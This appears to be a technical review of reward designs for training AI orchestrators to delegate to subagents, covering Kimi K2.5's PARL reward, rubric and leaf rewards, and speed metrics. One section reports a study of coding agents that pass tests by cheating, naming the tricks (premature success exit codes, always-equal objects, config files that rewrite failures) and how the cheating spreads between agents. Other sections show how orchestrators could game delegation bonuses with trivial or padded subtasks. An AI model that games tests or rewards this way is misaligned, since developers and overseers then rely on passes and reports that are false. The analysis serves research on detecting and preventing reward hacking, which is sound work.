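The orchestrator now writes both the subtask and its marking scheme, which could make cheating easier. Two features reduce this risk. The rubric score goes to the subagent that did the work, while the orchestrator is rewarded only for the verified result of the whole task. The researchers also train the rubrics against outside evidence. They run the same subtask several times, have a program or judge model label each run a success or a failure, and reward rubrics that score the successes higher.

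| Source of the subagents' scores | Crafting game | Cooking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program (crafting) or judge model (cooking) | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubrics without rubric training | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubrics with rubric training | 74.8% | 60.3% |

Most of the benefit on the cooking tasks depends on the outside evidence. When the researchers also rewarded rubrics for spreading their scores widely, which can be measured without outside labels, success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%. They acknowledge that the model could still learn to inflate its own scores, especially where outside checks are rare or unreliable.

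### When subagents pass by cheating

Even when an orchestrator assigns hard work, a subagent can make it look finished when it isn't. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied programs that pass their tests without solving the problem. One trick ends the test process with a success code before it can record a failure. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything. A third adds a configuration file that rewrites failed results as passes.

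The researchers trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. The models had already been trained on documents about the testing software, and the reward came from ordinary tests that all three tricks can fool. Each model's pass rate on those tests rose above its pass rate on a stricter check, which runs the program in isolation and compares its output with the expected answer. The tricks explained most of the gap between the two rates.

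The researchers then put a cheating model on a team with three honest coders. For each new problem, an orchestrator chose one of the four based on their earlier programs, their records on the ordinary tests, and labels for their size and cost. For comparison, the researchers replaced the cheating coder with a version of the same model that had not learned to cheat, keeping the label and cost unchanged. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than its replacement, even when the researchers removed the size and cost labels and asked only for as many correct solutions as possible.

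These orchestrators were following a record of passed tests, which led them to prefer the cheating coder even though nobody had trained them to. A training bonus for finished subtasks, scored by the same tests, would reinforce that preference because choosing the cheating coder would earn more reward.

Many orchestrators can't choose between workers because all their subagents are copies of one model, but they can still pass on a cheating strategy through their instructions. When Hu and colleagues had one of the cheating models write plans for other coders, 68% of its plans called for the configuration file. The coders hadn't been trained to cheat, but they often followed the plan. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, the share of problems with a confirmed cheat ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. With an honest planner, it was never above 1%.

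Cheating also spreads when one agent's work serves as an example for the next. Suppose each coder sees $k$ programs that passed the tests, and a small fraction $x$ of the passing programs are cheats. The chance that a coder sees a cheat is then about $kx$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes when it has seen none. The fraction of cheats among the programs it passes on is roughly

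$$x' \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

Cheating that starts out rare dies out if $k\theta_1/u_0$ is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. It is more likely to spread when $u_0$ is low, as on hard problems, where there are few honest solutions to dilute the cheats. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the researchers estimated this ratio at 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheating programs contained comments justifying the trick. Without such comments, the estimate was below 1.

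A verifier that reviews each program before passing it on multiplies this factor by the rate at which it accepts cheats, divided by the rate at which it accepts other passing programs. If the factor is 3.4, the verifier would have to accept cheats less than 30% as often as other passing programs to stop the spread. The verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the verifiers accepted more cheats when told that all the tests had passed, so a developer who uses a judge to back up a program check should probably not show the judge the check's result.

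Honest alternatives also reduce cheating. The researchers gave a model four candidate programs and asked for one final solution. The final program was almost never a cheat if at least one honest candidate had passed the tests, but when only the cheating candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in up to 43% of cases.

### A threshold for parallel calls

Other designs don't score subtasks at all. The reward that Yuan and colleagues gave ParaManager includes a diversity point, split into two all-or-nothing halves. ParaManager earns the first half, which is the parallelism term, by averaging at least 1.25 calls per round, and the second by using at least three different tools.

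The threshold deals well with inflated counts, because five calls over four rounds are enough and a sixth earns nothing more. It doesn't protect against trivial calls, because calls count whatever their purpose. Calling an agent counts against a cost budget, but running Python or searching Wikipedia directly does not. An orchestrator could spend one round running an empty Python script, searching for an arbitrary word and asking a reasoning agent a simple question, and then give its answer. It would earn the full diversity point, which is worth as much as a correct answer, and use only two of the eight cost units allowed without penalty.

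ParaManager shows no sign of having learned to do this. After training, Python accounted for 18% of its calls, and most of the rest went to agents that cost something to use. When Yuan and colleagues removed the diversity reward, accuracy levelled off earlier and lower, and the number of different tools per attempt fell quickly. They conclude that the reward encouraged more selective use of tools instead of needless calls. That seems plausible for their run, which lasted only 50 steps and started from examples of good orchestration. But the test removed both halves of the reward together, so it doesn't show what the parallelism term contributed.

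### A share of the solved task

Lyu and colleagues combine their rubrics with a reward for dividing the task well. Agents that spawn other agents form a tree, and its leaves are the agents that spawned nobody. Each decision to delegate earns

$$r_e = R \cdot \frac{|L(e)|}{|L(T)|},$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole task, $L(T)$ is the set of all leaves in the tree, and $L(e)$ is the set of leaves that came from delegation $e$. If four subagents fill in the company table correctly and none of them delegates further, each delegation earns 0.25. If the subagent with companies 31–40 splits its slow search between two more subagents, the tree has five leaves. That delegation then earns 0.4, and the other three earn 0.2 each.

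This reward needs no check on individual subtasks, and an attempt that fails the whole task earns nothing. It also gives no reason to inflate the count, because twenty subagents that report directly to the orchestrator share the same total as four, so each delegation earns 0.05 instead of 0.25.

Trivial hand-offs score near zero, as Lyu and colleagues expect, when the trivial piece is one leaf among many. But the formula gives every leaf equal weight and ignores the orchestrator's own work. If the orchestrator fills in all 40 companies alone and asks one subagent to count the rows, that subagent is the only leaf in the tree, so the delegation earns the full 1.0. Handing the entire task to one subagent also earns 1.0.

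Training compares these rewards across attempts. In a group of two successful attempts, one with the four useful subagents and one with the row counter, each useful delegation gets an advantage of $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$, while the trivial one gets $+0.75$. The reward can therefore make an orchestrator less likely to choose a sensible four-way split. An agent can also raise the share of a trivial branch by dividing it among more subagents.

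The pressure is weaker in practice than it looks from these numbers, because only two of every 20 training updates use the leaf reward, and those two adjust only the instructions an agent writes to a subagent. The comparison excludes attempts without any delegation, so the reward mainly affects what the model delegates and has little direct influence on whether it delegates.

The leaf reward had mixed results. Adding it to the trained rubrics raised average success on the cooking tasks from 60.3% to 65.1%, and on the hardest ones from 5.4% to 22.9%. But success on medium cooking tasks fell from 92.6% to 85.0%, and the average in the crafting game hardly changed. Adding the leaf reward to Gandhi and colleagues' method without rubrics made almost no difference on either benchmark. These success rates don't measure whether the model delegated fewer trivial pieces.

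The table below applies each reward to the company table. It assumes that the final table is correct, that every subagent completes its subtask, and that the orchestrator makes its own calls one at a time.

| What the orchestrator does | Count bonus ($\lambda = 0.4$) | Averaged bonus ($\lambda = 0.4$) | Parallel-call threshold | Leaf reward, per delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ten companies to each of four subagents | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
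| Searches alone and spawns 20 subagents for trivial checks | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Searches alone and spawns one subagent for a trivial check | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hands the whole task to one subagent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

The useful split in the top row never earns strictly more than all the others under any of these rewards. The orchestrator learns to prefer it only if it produces a better final answer often enough to outweigh any difference in these rewards.

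### Judging subagents without paying the orchestrator

A developer can still use judgements about subtasks without turning them into income for the orchestrator. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains an orchestrator and its subagents together for research tasks, with a team reward $R$ that depends only on the final answer. The method pays no bonus for delegating, for favourable labels or for speed. It labels each subagent helpful, harmful or neutral, and uses the label to limit that subagent's share of the team's advantage $A$:

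$$A_{\text{sub}} = \begin{cases} \max(A, 0) & \text{if the subagent helped,} \\ \min(A, 0) & \text{if it did harm,} \\ A & \text{if it was neutral.} \end{cases}$$

Each subagent is rewarded according to a label on its own work. A subagent that found the right revenue figures isn't penalised if the orchestrator later garbles the table, and one that supplied wrong figures gets no credit even if the final answer turns out well. The labels can be mistaken, which will reinforce the wrong behaviour in a subagent. But they don't count towards the orchestrator's reward, so it gains nothing by creating twenty easy subtasks that all get favourable labels.

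The method can't start delegation, because an orchestrator that never spawns subagents produces none to label. It suits a model that already delegates but whose subagents need better feedback. If a model has stopped delegating, the developer still needs a warm start, suitable tasks or a temporary bonus. Of the bonuses for finished subtasks, the averaged one is safer, preferably combined with a check that the subagents can't tamper with and a judge with access to the whole task.

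## Kimi K2.5's three-part reward, term by term

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and it remains the best-documented case of a company training a large commercial model to orchestrate. Kimi Team add two temporary bonuses to the outcome reward, one for spawning subagents and one for the share of subagents that finish. They call the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Its reward for a solution $y$ to a task $x$ is

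$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the two bonuses, and Kimi Team lower both to zero over training. In the launch post, they describe this as staged reward shaping that encourages parallel work early on and emphasizes task success later.

### What each term is for

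The outcome reward, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the success and quality of the final solution. Kimi Team evidently didn't expect it to be enough to get delegation started, because they added the instantiation (spawning) reward, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, to counter serial collapse. Like any bonus for spawning, it can also lead to spurious parallelism.

Kimi Team added the finish rate, $r_{\text{finish}}$, to prevent that exploit. If an orchestrator spawns thirty subagents with half-written instructions, many will run out of steps or return nothing usable, and the rate will be low. Kimi Team write that rewarding completed subtasks enforces feasibility and guides the orchestrator towards "valid and effective decompositions". The claim about feasibility seems right, but a feasible subtask needn't be an effective one. For example, a subagent told to count the rows of the company table will finish every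 time, even if the count doesn't help with the task.

The two bonuses also interact. Gandhi and colleagues' crafting experiment suggested that rewarding a success rate is safer than rewarding a count, but if $r_{\text{parallel}}$ grows with the number of subagents, the combined reward still depends on a count.

The outcome reward inherits any flaw in the program or model that scores the answer. It also gives equally good answers the same reward, even if one took ten unnecessary subagents.

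### Why the subagents don't learn

Kimi Team's frozen subagents run on saved copies of the model from partway through training. In training, a subagent's report is like a search result. The orchestrator learns how to ask for it and what to do with it, but the training update excludes the steps that produced it.

The subagents are frozen because it is hard to work out how much credit each one deserves, and because freezing them keeps training stable. If the subagents change while the orchestrator is learning to use them, a plan that worked earlier may stop working for reasons unrelated to the plan. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach is in training.

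Freezing the subagents also keeps them from joining in the reward hacking, although Kimi Team don't mention this advantage. If the subagents were also learning and shared in the finish bonus, they could learn to report success sooner, or to answer an easier question than the one they received, which would raise the finish rate without improving the work.

The orchestrator can still learn to exploit the subagents' existing habits. If the saved model tends to declare success when its instructions are vague, vague instructions raise the finish rate, and training will reinforce them. Freezing also preserves any bad habits the subagents picked up before this stage.

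A rising finish rate is easier to interpret when the subagents are frozen. They aren't getting better, so either the orchestrator is writing better instructions or it is handing out easier work. However, Kimi Team began with small subagents to save computing and later switched to larger ones, so the switch alone could have made the finish rate jump. An orchestrator that has learned to work with weak subagents may also have learned to cut tasks into smaller pieces than the larger subagents need. Kimi Team don't report whether this happened.

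### Four attempts at one task

The numbers in this example are invented. Let both weights be 0.2, let the instantiation reward be the number of subagents divided by 10, and let the finish rate be zero when there are no subagents. The orchestrator scores 0.60 on the task when it does the work itself, whether or not it also spawns useless subagents. Actually splitting the work among four subagents, with 90% of the subtasks finished on average, raises the task score to 0.75 and gives a total reward of $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.01$.

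| What the orchestrator does | Both weights zero | Instantiation reward only | Finish rate only | Both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spawns ten subagents, of which one finishes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Spawns ten subagents on trivial pieces, and all finish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Splits the task four ways, and 90% finish | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

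With both bonuses, the real split scores highest, but only 0.01 above the trivial delegation. If these four attempts form a group, their mean reward is about 0.86. The real split then gets an advantage of +0.15 and the trivial delegation +0.14, so training would reinforce both almost equally.

The middle columns separate the effects of the two bonuses. Adding the finish rate to the instantiation reward increases the real split's lead over the mostly unfinished subagents from 0.03 to 0.19, as Kimi Team intended. But it reduces the real split's lead over the trivial pieces from 0.03 to 0.01, because easy pieces finish more often than hard ones and the finish rate doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing.

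In this example, the finish rate works better without the instantiation reward, since the real split then leads by 0.13. However, a single trivial subagent would earn the full finish bonus while providing little parallelism. An orchestrator could also hand its whole task to one subagent, which counts as serial collapse according to Moonshot's help page. If the subagent finishes and the task score stays at 0.60, the orchestrator earns 0.80 with the finish rate alone and 0.82 with both bonuses, both more than it would earn by working alone.

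Early in training, the trivial pieces could earn much more than the real split. Suppose an inexperienced orchestrator's four-way split finishes only 60% of its subtasks and scores 0.50 on the task. With both bonuses, it earns 0.70, which is more than the 0.60 for working alone, so the bonuses do keep delegation from dying out. But the ten trivial pieces still earn 1.00. Changing the size of the bonuses doesn't help, because if both weights equal $\lambda$, the four-way split earns $0.50 + \lambda$ and the trivial pieces earn $0.60 + 2\lambda$, which is more at any weight. If the orchestrator starts delegating trivial pieces early on, the reward favors continuing to do so for as long as the bonuses last.

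Setting the weights to zero separates real work from trivial work. The four scores become 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75, and only the real split scores higher than the rest. But ten useless subagents now score the same as none, so the reward gives the model no incentive to stop creating them.

The same goes for padding added to useful work. While the bonuses last, an orchestrator can earn a higher total reward than any row of the table by combining the real split with six trivial subagents. Its finish rate rises to 96%, it gets the full instantiation reward, and its total is 1.14. After the bonuses end, the padded and plain versions both earn 0.75. An orchestrator trained this way could end up delegating well but wastefully, and the waste would not show in its task scores.

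Some other part of the training would have to discourage the padding. Kimi Team's limit on critical steps doesn't do so directly, because idle subagents that run alongside slower ones leave the critical path unchanged. Kimi Team also describes a reward for saving tokens, tested on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Training alternates between a phase in which the model can write up to the usual maximum and one in which a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds a length budget. The budget applies only to problems that the model already solves often enough, and is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training. This reduced output by 25 to 30% with little effect on accuracy.

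Kimi Team don't specify whether this budget applied to the orchestrator's training, or whether it would count the subagents' tokens. If it counted only the orchestrator's tokens, it might make the problem worse, because the orchestrator could stay within its budget by passing its work to subagents.

### When to withdraw the bonuses

Kimi Team lower the auxiliary reward weights during training so that the final model optimises for the task itself. They don't explain how they chose the timing, but we can see from how training uses advantages what can go wrong if the weights are lowered too early or too late.

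If the developer removes the bonuses too early, the orchestrator may collapse into serial work. In the 40-company example with all-or-nothing scoring, delegating did as well as working alone when each subagent succeeded about 88% of the time. If the developer removes the bonuses when subagents succeed 85% of the time, delegating attempts succeed only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for working alone, and training starts to discourage delegation again. At 90%, delegating attempts succeed 66% of the time, and delegation can survive without the bonuses. These two cases would be hard to distinguish by total reward. A developer should therefore compare the task scores of delegating and serial attempts, excluding the bonuses, and keep the bonuses until delegating attempts score higher.

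The break-even point also moves during training. As the orchestrator gets better at working alone, delegation has to achieve more to be worthwhile, while a switch to larger subagents makes it easier for delegation to be worthwhile. Under a plan like Kimi Team's, withdrawing the bonuses just before such a switch would be a mistake.

If the bonuses last too long, the orchestrator may form habits that training can't easily undo. Suppose that by the time they end, it does the task itself and spawns trivial subagents in 99% of attempts, and tries a real four-way split in the other 1%. The real split now scores 0.15 higher, but 85% of groups of 16 attempts won't contain one. The same arithmetic applies to serial collapse, except that here the orchestrator appears to be delegating. Harmless padding is even more persistent, because removing it doesn't raise the score.

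Reducing the bonus weights gradually helps somewhat with this. If both bonuses have weight $\lambda$, the competent split in the table earns $0.75 + 1.3\lambda$ and the trivial pieces earn $0.60 + 2\lambda$, so the competent split scores higher once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.21. The clumsy early split beats working alone as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.10. Between 0.10 and about 0.21, the bonuses still encourage a beginner to delegate but no longer favour trivial pieces over competent work. Real tasks won't have such clear boundaries, and some may have no range of weights that does both. But a slow decline gives training more time near a useful weight than a sudden cut would.

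The order in which the two weights reach zero may also matter. If the finish-rate weight reaches zero first, the orchestrator can again earn the instantiation reward for subagents that never complete anything. If the instantiation weight reaches zero first, the orchestrator can collect the full finish-rate reward with one trivial subagent. Kimi Team report only that both weights end at zero.

### What the results show

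Kimi Team plot accuracy and the average level of parallelism over training, and both rise steadily. This is encouraging, because an orchestrator that spawned subagents only for the bonuses should have become less parallel, or at least stopped becoming more parallel, as the weights on those bonuses fell. But the plot doesn't show when the weights fell, so most of the rise in parallelism could have come while the bonuses were large.

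Kimi Team also caption the plot differently in its two published versions, calling the rising score training accuracy in the technical report and reward in the launch post. If it were the total reward, it would rise with parallelism almost automatically while the bonuses were in force. The plot probably shows accuracy, because the launch post's own description of the image refers to accuracy.

Kimi Team test the finished model on three benchmarks, both working alone and as Agent Swarm, their name for the orchestrator with its subagents. BrowseComp consists of questions that take many steps of web research to answer. WideSearch requires collecting large amounts of information from the web, much like the company table. The third benchmark, Moonshot's own, includes downloading files in bulk, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

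| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp is large mainly because the single agent fails any question on which it runs out of context. When Kimi Team let it discard its history and continue, its score rose to 74.9, only 3.5 points behind Agent Swarm. Both BrowseComp scores come from single runs. The single agent on WideSearch couldn't discard its history either, so some of the 6.3-point gain there may have the same explanation. Extra context is a real benefit of delegation, but a developer can get much of it more cheaply by letting a single agent discard its history. Kimi Team designed the tasks in its in-house benchmark to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

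The results for speed are stronger. On WideSearch, Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference time. Agent Swarm's time stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that reference, which made it 3 to 4.5 times faster. In the launch post, Kimi Team give the same range for the reduction in critical steps.

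Agent Swarm's extra speed and accuracy take more computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator can take at most 15 steps, but each subagent it spawns can take up to 100. According to Moonshot AI's help page, an Agent Swarm task uses several times as many credits as an ordinary one. Comparing Agent Swarm with a single agent therefore doesn't show how well the single agent would do with the same total computation. The help page also claims that Agent Swarm raised BrowseComp accuracy from 15.9% to 33.3%, which doesn't match any result in the technical report. Moonshot doesn't give the settings behind those figures.

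These comparisons show that K2.5 does better with subagents than without them, but they don't test the reward, because the model had the same training in both cases. To find out what PARL contributed, Kimi Team would have to give the same tools to a version of K2.5 trained without it. Some of the delegation may come from prompting. Kimi Team say that their training tasks contain no instruction to work in parallel, but they print a description of the tool for assigning subtasks with their evaluation settings, and it includes advice to launch several agents at once "whenever possible, to maximize performance".

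The benchmark scores also don't show how many of the subagents were useful. Kimi Team published an outline of one long run, in which K2.5 builds a web page from 24 hours of video-game footage split into 32 files. Following a written instruction to use subagents for large videos, it spawns one per file, which seems sensible. It then spawns nine more to cut short clips for the page. The outline includes the instructions for one of these, which has to extract ten seconds of video using a command the orchestrator has already written out. The orchestrator could probably have run all nine commands itself from one short script. The nine subagents may have saved a little time, and one run that Moonshot picked as a showcase doesn't establish a pattern, but a habit left over from the bonuses would produce this kind of delegation.

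### What Moonshot hasn't published

Kimi Team leave out most of the details needed to reproduce the reward. They don't give the weights or the schedule for reducing them. They also don't define a finished subtask, so it isn't clear whether a subagent has to return the right answer or just any answer. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, a news article about the release, also notes that Moonshot disclosed little about how it built the model.

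The published formula leaves out how the instantiation reward is calculated, and this matters a good deal. In the invented example, the reward grew with every subagent up to ten, and the real split beat the trivial pieces by 0.01. Under another rule that fits the same formula, an attempt would earn the full instantiation reward for spawning two subagents and nothing extra for spawning more. The real split would then earn 1.13 and the trivial pieces would still earn 1.00, a gap of 0.13.

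Kimi Team also don't report any training runs that omit the instantiation reward, omit the finish rate, or keep the bonuses to the end. They say the bonuses address serial collapse and spurious parallelism, but they don't show how often either problem occurred or how much each bonus reduced it. Their reasons for the design are plausible, and the finished model works well, but this evidence doesn't show whether both bonuses were necessary.

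### Later Kimi models

Moonshot AI's later documents add little about the reward. *Kimi K2.6*, the launch post for the April 2026 model, reports an increase in the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, but doesn't describe how the training changed. The help page from the K2.6 period explains the three-part reward in plain language and confirms that the weights of the two bonuses fall during training.

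A newer help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, reports that the system now runs on Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It still describes frozen subagents and a reward with the same three parts, but leaves out the gradual withdrawal, probably because the description was shortened rather than because the method changed. It is unclear whether Moonshot repeated the whole procedure for K3. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions a run with more than 20 concurrent subagents but doesn't discuss how the model learned to use them. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the technical report, outlines a process in which Moonshot trains several expert models by reinforcement learning and then distils them into one. The outline lists no delegation reward, but it is so brief that it could easily have omitted one.

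The newer benchmark scores are more informative. In all the single-agent BrowseComp runs reported below, the agent could clear or compress its context.

| Model | BrowseComp, single agent | BrowseComp, Agent Swarm | WideSearch, single agent | WideSearch, Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 78.4 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 80.8 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2 | – | – | – |

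K2.6 working alone scores higher on both benchmarks than K2.5 with subagents, although on WideSearch K2.6 also had help managing its context that K2.5 lacked. On BrowseComp, K3 alone beats K2.6 with subagents. Even without context management, K3 scores 90.4 with a million-token context window. Delegation may still make K3 faster or better, but Moonshot hasn't published a comparison. A developer who reuses K2.5's reward on a stronger model should check again whether delegation helps on the training tasks, because the bonuses will encourage the model to spawn subagents either way.

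## Rewarding speed: critical steps, concurrency and acceleration ratios

A speed bonus seems more direct than a delegation bonus, since finishing sooner is often the reason to delegate. Elapsed time varies with server load, so most developers calculate a measure of speed from the steps or tokens in each attempt. Some of these measures can improve even when the task takes just as long or longer.

The most important difference is between metrics that measure the critical path and metrics that divide total work by it. The useless fifth subagent in the company table raised the ratio without changing the critical path, so a bonus based on the ratio would have rewarded its 30 steps.

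### Critical steps

Kimi Team divide each attempt into stages. In a stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or spawns a group of subagents and waits for all of them. Let $m_t$ be the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ (usually one) and $n_{t,i}$ the number that subagent $i$ takes. The number of critical steps is then

$$\sum_t \bigl(m_t + \max_i n_{t,i}\bigr).$$

Only the slowest subagent in each group counts toward the critical steps. Suppose a task consists of 40 one-step lookups, and delegating adds one step to spawn the subagents and one to combine their reports.

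| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all 40 lookups | 40 | 40 |
| Four subagents do 10 each | 12 | 42 |
| Four subagents do 25, 5, 5 and 5 | 27 | 42 |
| Four subagents do 10 each, and 20 dummy subagents take 3 steps each | 12 | 102 |

The even split beats the uneven one, as it should. The dummies more than double the total work but leave the critical steps at 12. Kimi Team are right that surplus subtasks bring "little benefit" under this measure, but it doesn't penalize them either. Zhang's survey credits critical steps with distinguishing real parallel progress from padding, which is only partly true. The measure doesn't count padding as progress, but it gives a padded attempt the same score as an equally fast one without padding.

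It discourages padding slightly in two situations. If the orchestrator spawns the dummies in a separate stage, they add four critical steps, one to spawn them and three to run them. A dummy can also get stuck and become the slowest member of its group. If each has a 1% chance of this, the chance that at least one of 20 delays the whole task is about 18%.

Kimi Team limit the number of critical steps in training and evaluation, but don't include it among the three terms in their reward. With a limit of 15 critical steps, the serial plan and the uneven split would run out of steps, while the even split would finish with or without its dummies. With a limit of 50, all four plans would finish, so the limit wouldn't favour the faster ones. A small penalty for each critical step would still favour shorter paths below the limit, but it wouldn't penalise the dummies.

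### What a step hides

Steps vary in how long they take. Suppose each subagent in the even split requests five lookups at once, so that ten lookups take two steps and the critical steps fall from 12 to 4. If the search service handles the five requests together, the task finishes sooner. If it handles them one by one, much less time is saved than the drop in critical steps suggests.

A step count also doesn't measure how much thinking each step contains. A model writes its tokens one after another, so three steps of 500 tokens take about as long to write as one step of 1,500, but merging the three into one lowers the count by two. An orchestrator under pressure to use fewer steps therefore has a reason to write longer ones. Kimi Team don't report whether theirs did.

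Other versions of the measure leave out parts of the job. *From Delegation to Coordination* counts tool calls but excludes the step where a subagent writes its report. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts the workers' actions but excludes the planner's reasoning and the merging of results. A planner could reason for ten minutes without raising the count. Both papers use their counts for evaluation, where such gaps do less harm than in a reward that a model trains against for thousands of attempts.

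### The concurrency ratio

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens instead of steps. Its method, AsyncThink, trains a model to split its thinking about puzzles and mathematics problems between an orchestrator and subagents. The orchestrator can keep writing while the subagents work, and it pauses only if it asks for a result that isn't ready.

To find the critical path, Chi and colleagues cut the orchestrator's text into fragments at each join, the point where it collects a subagent's result. It gets past join $i$ at time

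$$l_i = \max\left(l_{i-1} + f_i,\;\; l_{j-1} + f_j^{\text{before}} + f^{\text{sub}}\right),$$

measured in tokens. The first expression is the time at which the orchestrator reaches the join, after writing the $f_i$ tokens of fragment $i$. The second is the time at which the subagent finishes. The orchestrator spawned it in fragment $j$, after writing $f_j^{\text{before}}$ tokens of that fragment, and the subagent then wrote $f^{\text{sub}}$ tokens of its own.

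For example, an orchestrator writes 100 tokens, spawns a subagent that needs 500, writes 200 more and requests the result. It reaches the join at 300 tokens, but the subagent finishes at 600, so the orchestrator waits. If it then writes a final 150 tokens, the critical path is 750 tokens long and the total work is 950.

The speed bonus doesn't use this length directly. It uses the average number of agents at work,

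$$\eta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t, \qquad R_\eta = \frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is the length of the critical path, $a_t$ is the number of agents writing at moment $t$, $c$ is the number allowed at once and $\tau$ is a cap. Chi and colleagues define $a_t$ as the number of active subagents, but their results make sense only if the orchestrator counts as well. With room for one subagent, $\eta/c$ could otherwise never exceed 50%, and they report 64.7%.

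If $a_t$ includes the orchestrator, the sum of all the $a_t$ is the total number of tokens, so $\eta$ is total work divided by the critical path. In the example, $\eta$ is 950/750, and with four agents allowed, $\eta/c$ is 32%. If the orchestrator spawns two more subagents alongside the first, and each writes 400 unneeded tokens, total work rises to 1,750 tokens and $\eta/c$ rises to 58%, but the critical path is still 750 tokens, so the answer arrives no sooner.

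Chi and colleagues included the cap because a model can usually raise its concurrency more easily than it can find correct answers. They don't publish its value. If $\tau$ were 0.5, the honest attempt would earn 63% of the bonus and the padded one would earn all of it. A third useless subagent would add nothing, so the cap limits the gain from padding, but the first two would still raise the reward.

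The total reward is the accuracy reward plus $\lambda R_\eta$ unless the orchestrator makes a format error, so wrong answers also earn the speed bonus. This may have mattered early on, because after its supervised warm start the model fully solved none of the number puzzles and only 3.6% of the problems from AMC-23, a mathematics competition. When every attempt in a group fails, the busiest one gets the highest reward. The list of format errors also omits spawning a subagent and never collecting its result, and such a subagent could keep writing without delaying anything.

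In practice the bonus did shorten the critical path. Chi and colleagues trained their model with and without it.

| Task | Speed bonus | Accuracy | $\eta/c$ | Critical path (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 2 agents | Yes | 89.0% | 64.7% | 4,525 |
| Number puzzles, 2 agents | No | 85.3% | 61.3% | 6,251 |
| AMC-23, 4 agents | Yes | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1,460 |
| AMC-23, 4 agents | No | 71.3% | 26.1% | 1,933 |

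Padding can't explain the shorter paths, because it would have raised only the ratio. In the mathematics results, the model trained without the bonus had become almost completely serial, since its ratio was close to the 25% that one agent working alone gives when four are allowed. The bonus therefore seems to have worked partly by preventing serial collapse. The ratios imply roughly 2,600 tokens of total work with the bonus and 2,000 without it. The model did about 30% more work to finish about 25% sooner, and some of that extra work could still be padding.

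A concurrency ratio shows whether agents work at the same time, which a count of subagents does not. Without the warm start, the model learned to spawn subagents but had only one agent working at a time, and its ratios stayed at exactly 50% and 25%. Chi and colleagues also tried an extra reward for spawning a subagent after collecting an earlier result, hoping the model would build on what it had merged. Training became unstable, and the model sometimes settled into spawning, waiting and spawning again, which repeatedly meets the condition for the reward but is close to working serially.

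A model with high concurrency can also answer more slowly than a serial model. On small Sudoku puzzles, AsyncThink's critical path averaged 2,853 tokens, compared with 2,056 for the serial model, although AsyncThink solved more of the puzzles (89.4% versus 65.7%). *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, reports the average number of subagents running and the time saved by running them in parallel as separate measures. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

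### The acceleration ratio

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to divide its reasoning on mathematics problems into parallel threads. A thread resembles a subagent without tools. It works on one part of the problem, can't see the other threads and returns its text to the main line of reasoning. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus a speed bonus of

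$$R_{\text{accel}} = \min(0.5\,\eta,\ 0.2), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number of tokens on the longest path and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number in the whole attempt. Wrong answers earn no bonus, and the bonus reaches its maximum when $\eta$ is 0.4.

The formula for $\eta$ is now different, but it carries the same information. If $s$ is total work divided by the critical path, the acceleration ratio is $1 - 1/s$. This ratio rises whenever $s$ rises, even if $s$ rises only because of useless extra work. The four attempts below all reach the correct answer.

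| Attempt | Longest path | Total tokens | $\eta$ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial solution | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same work, divided well | 7,200 | 12,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Serial solution plus a redundant 8,000-token branch | 12,000 | 20,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
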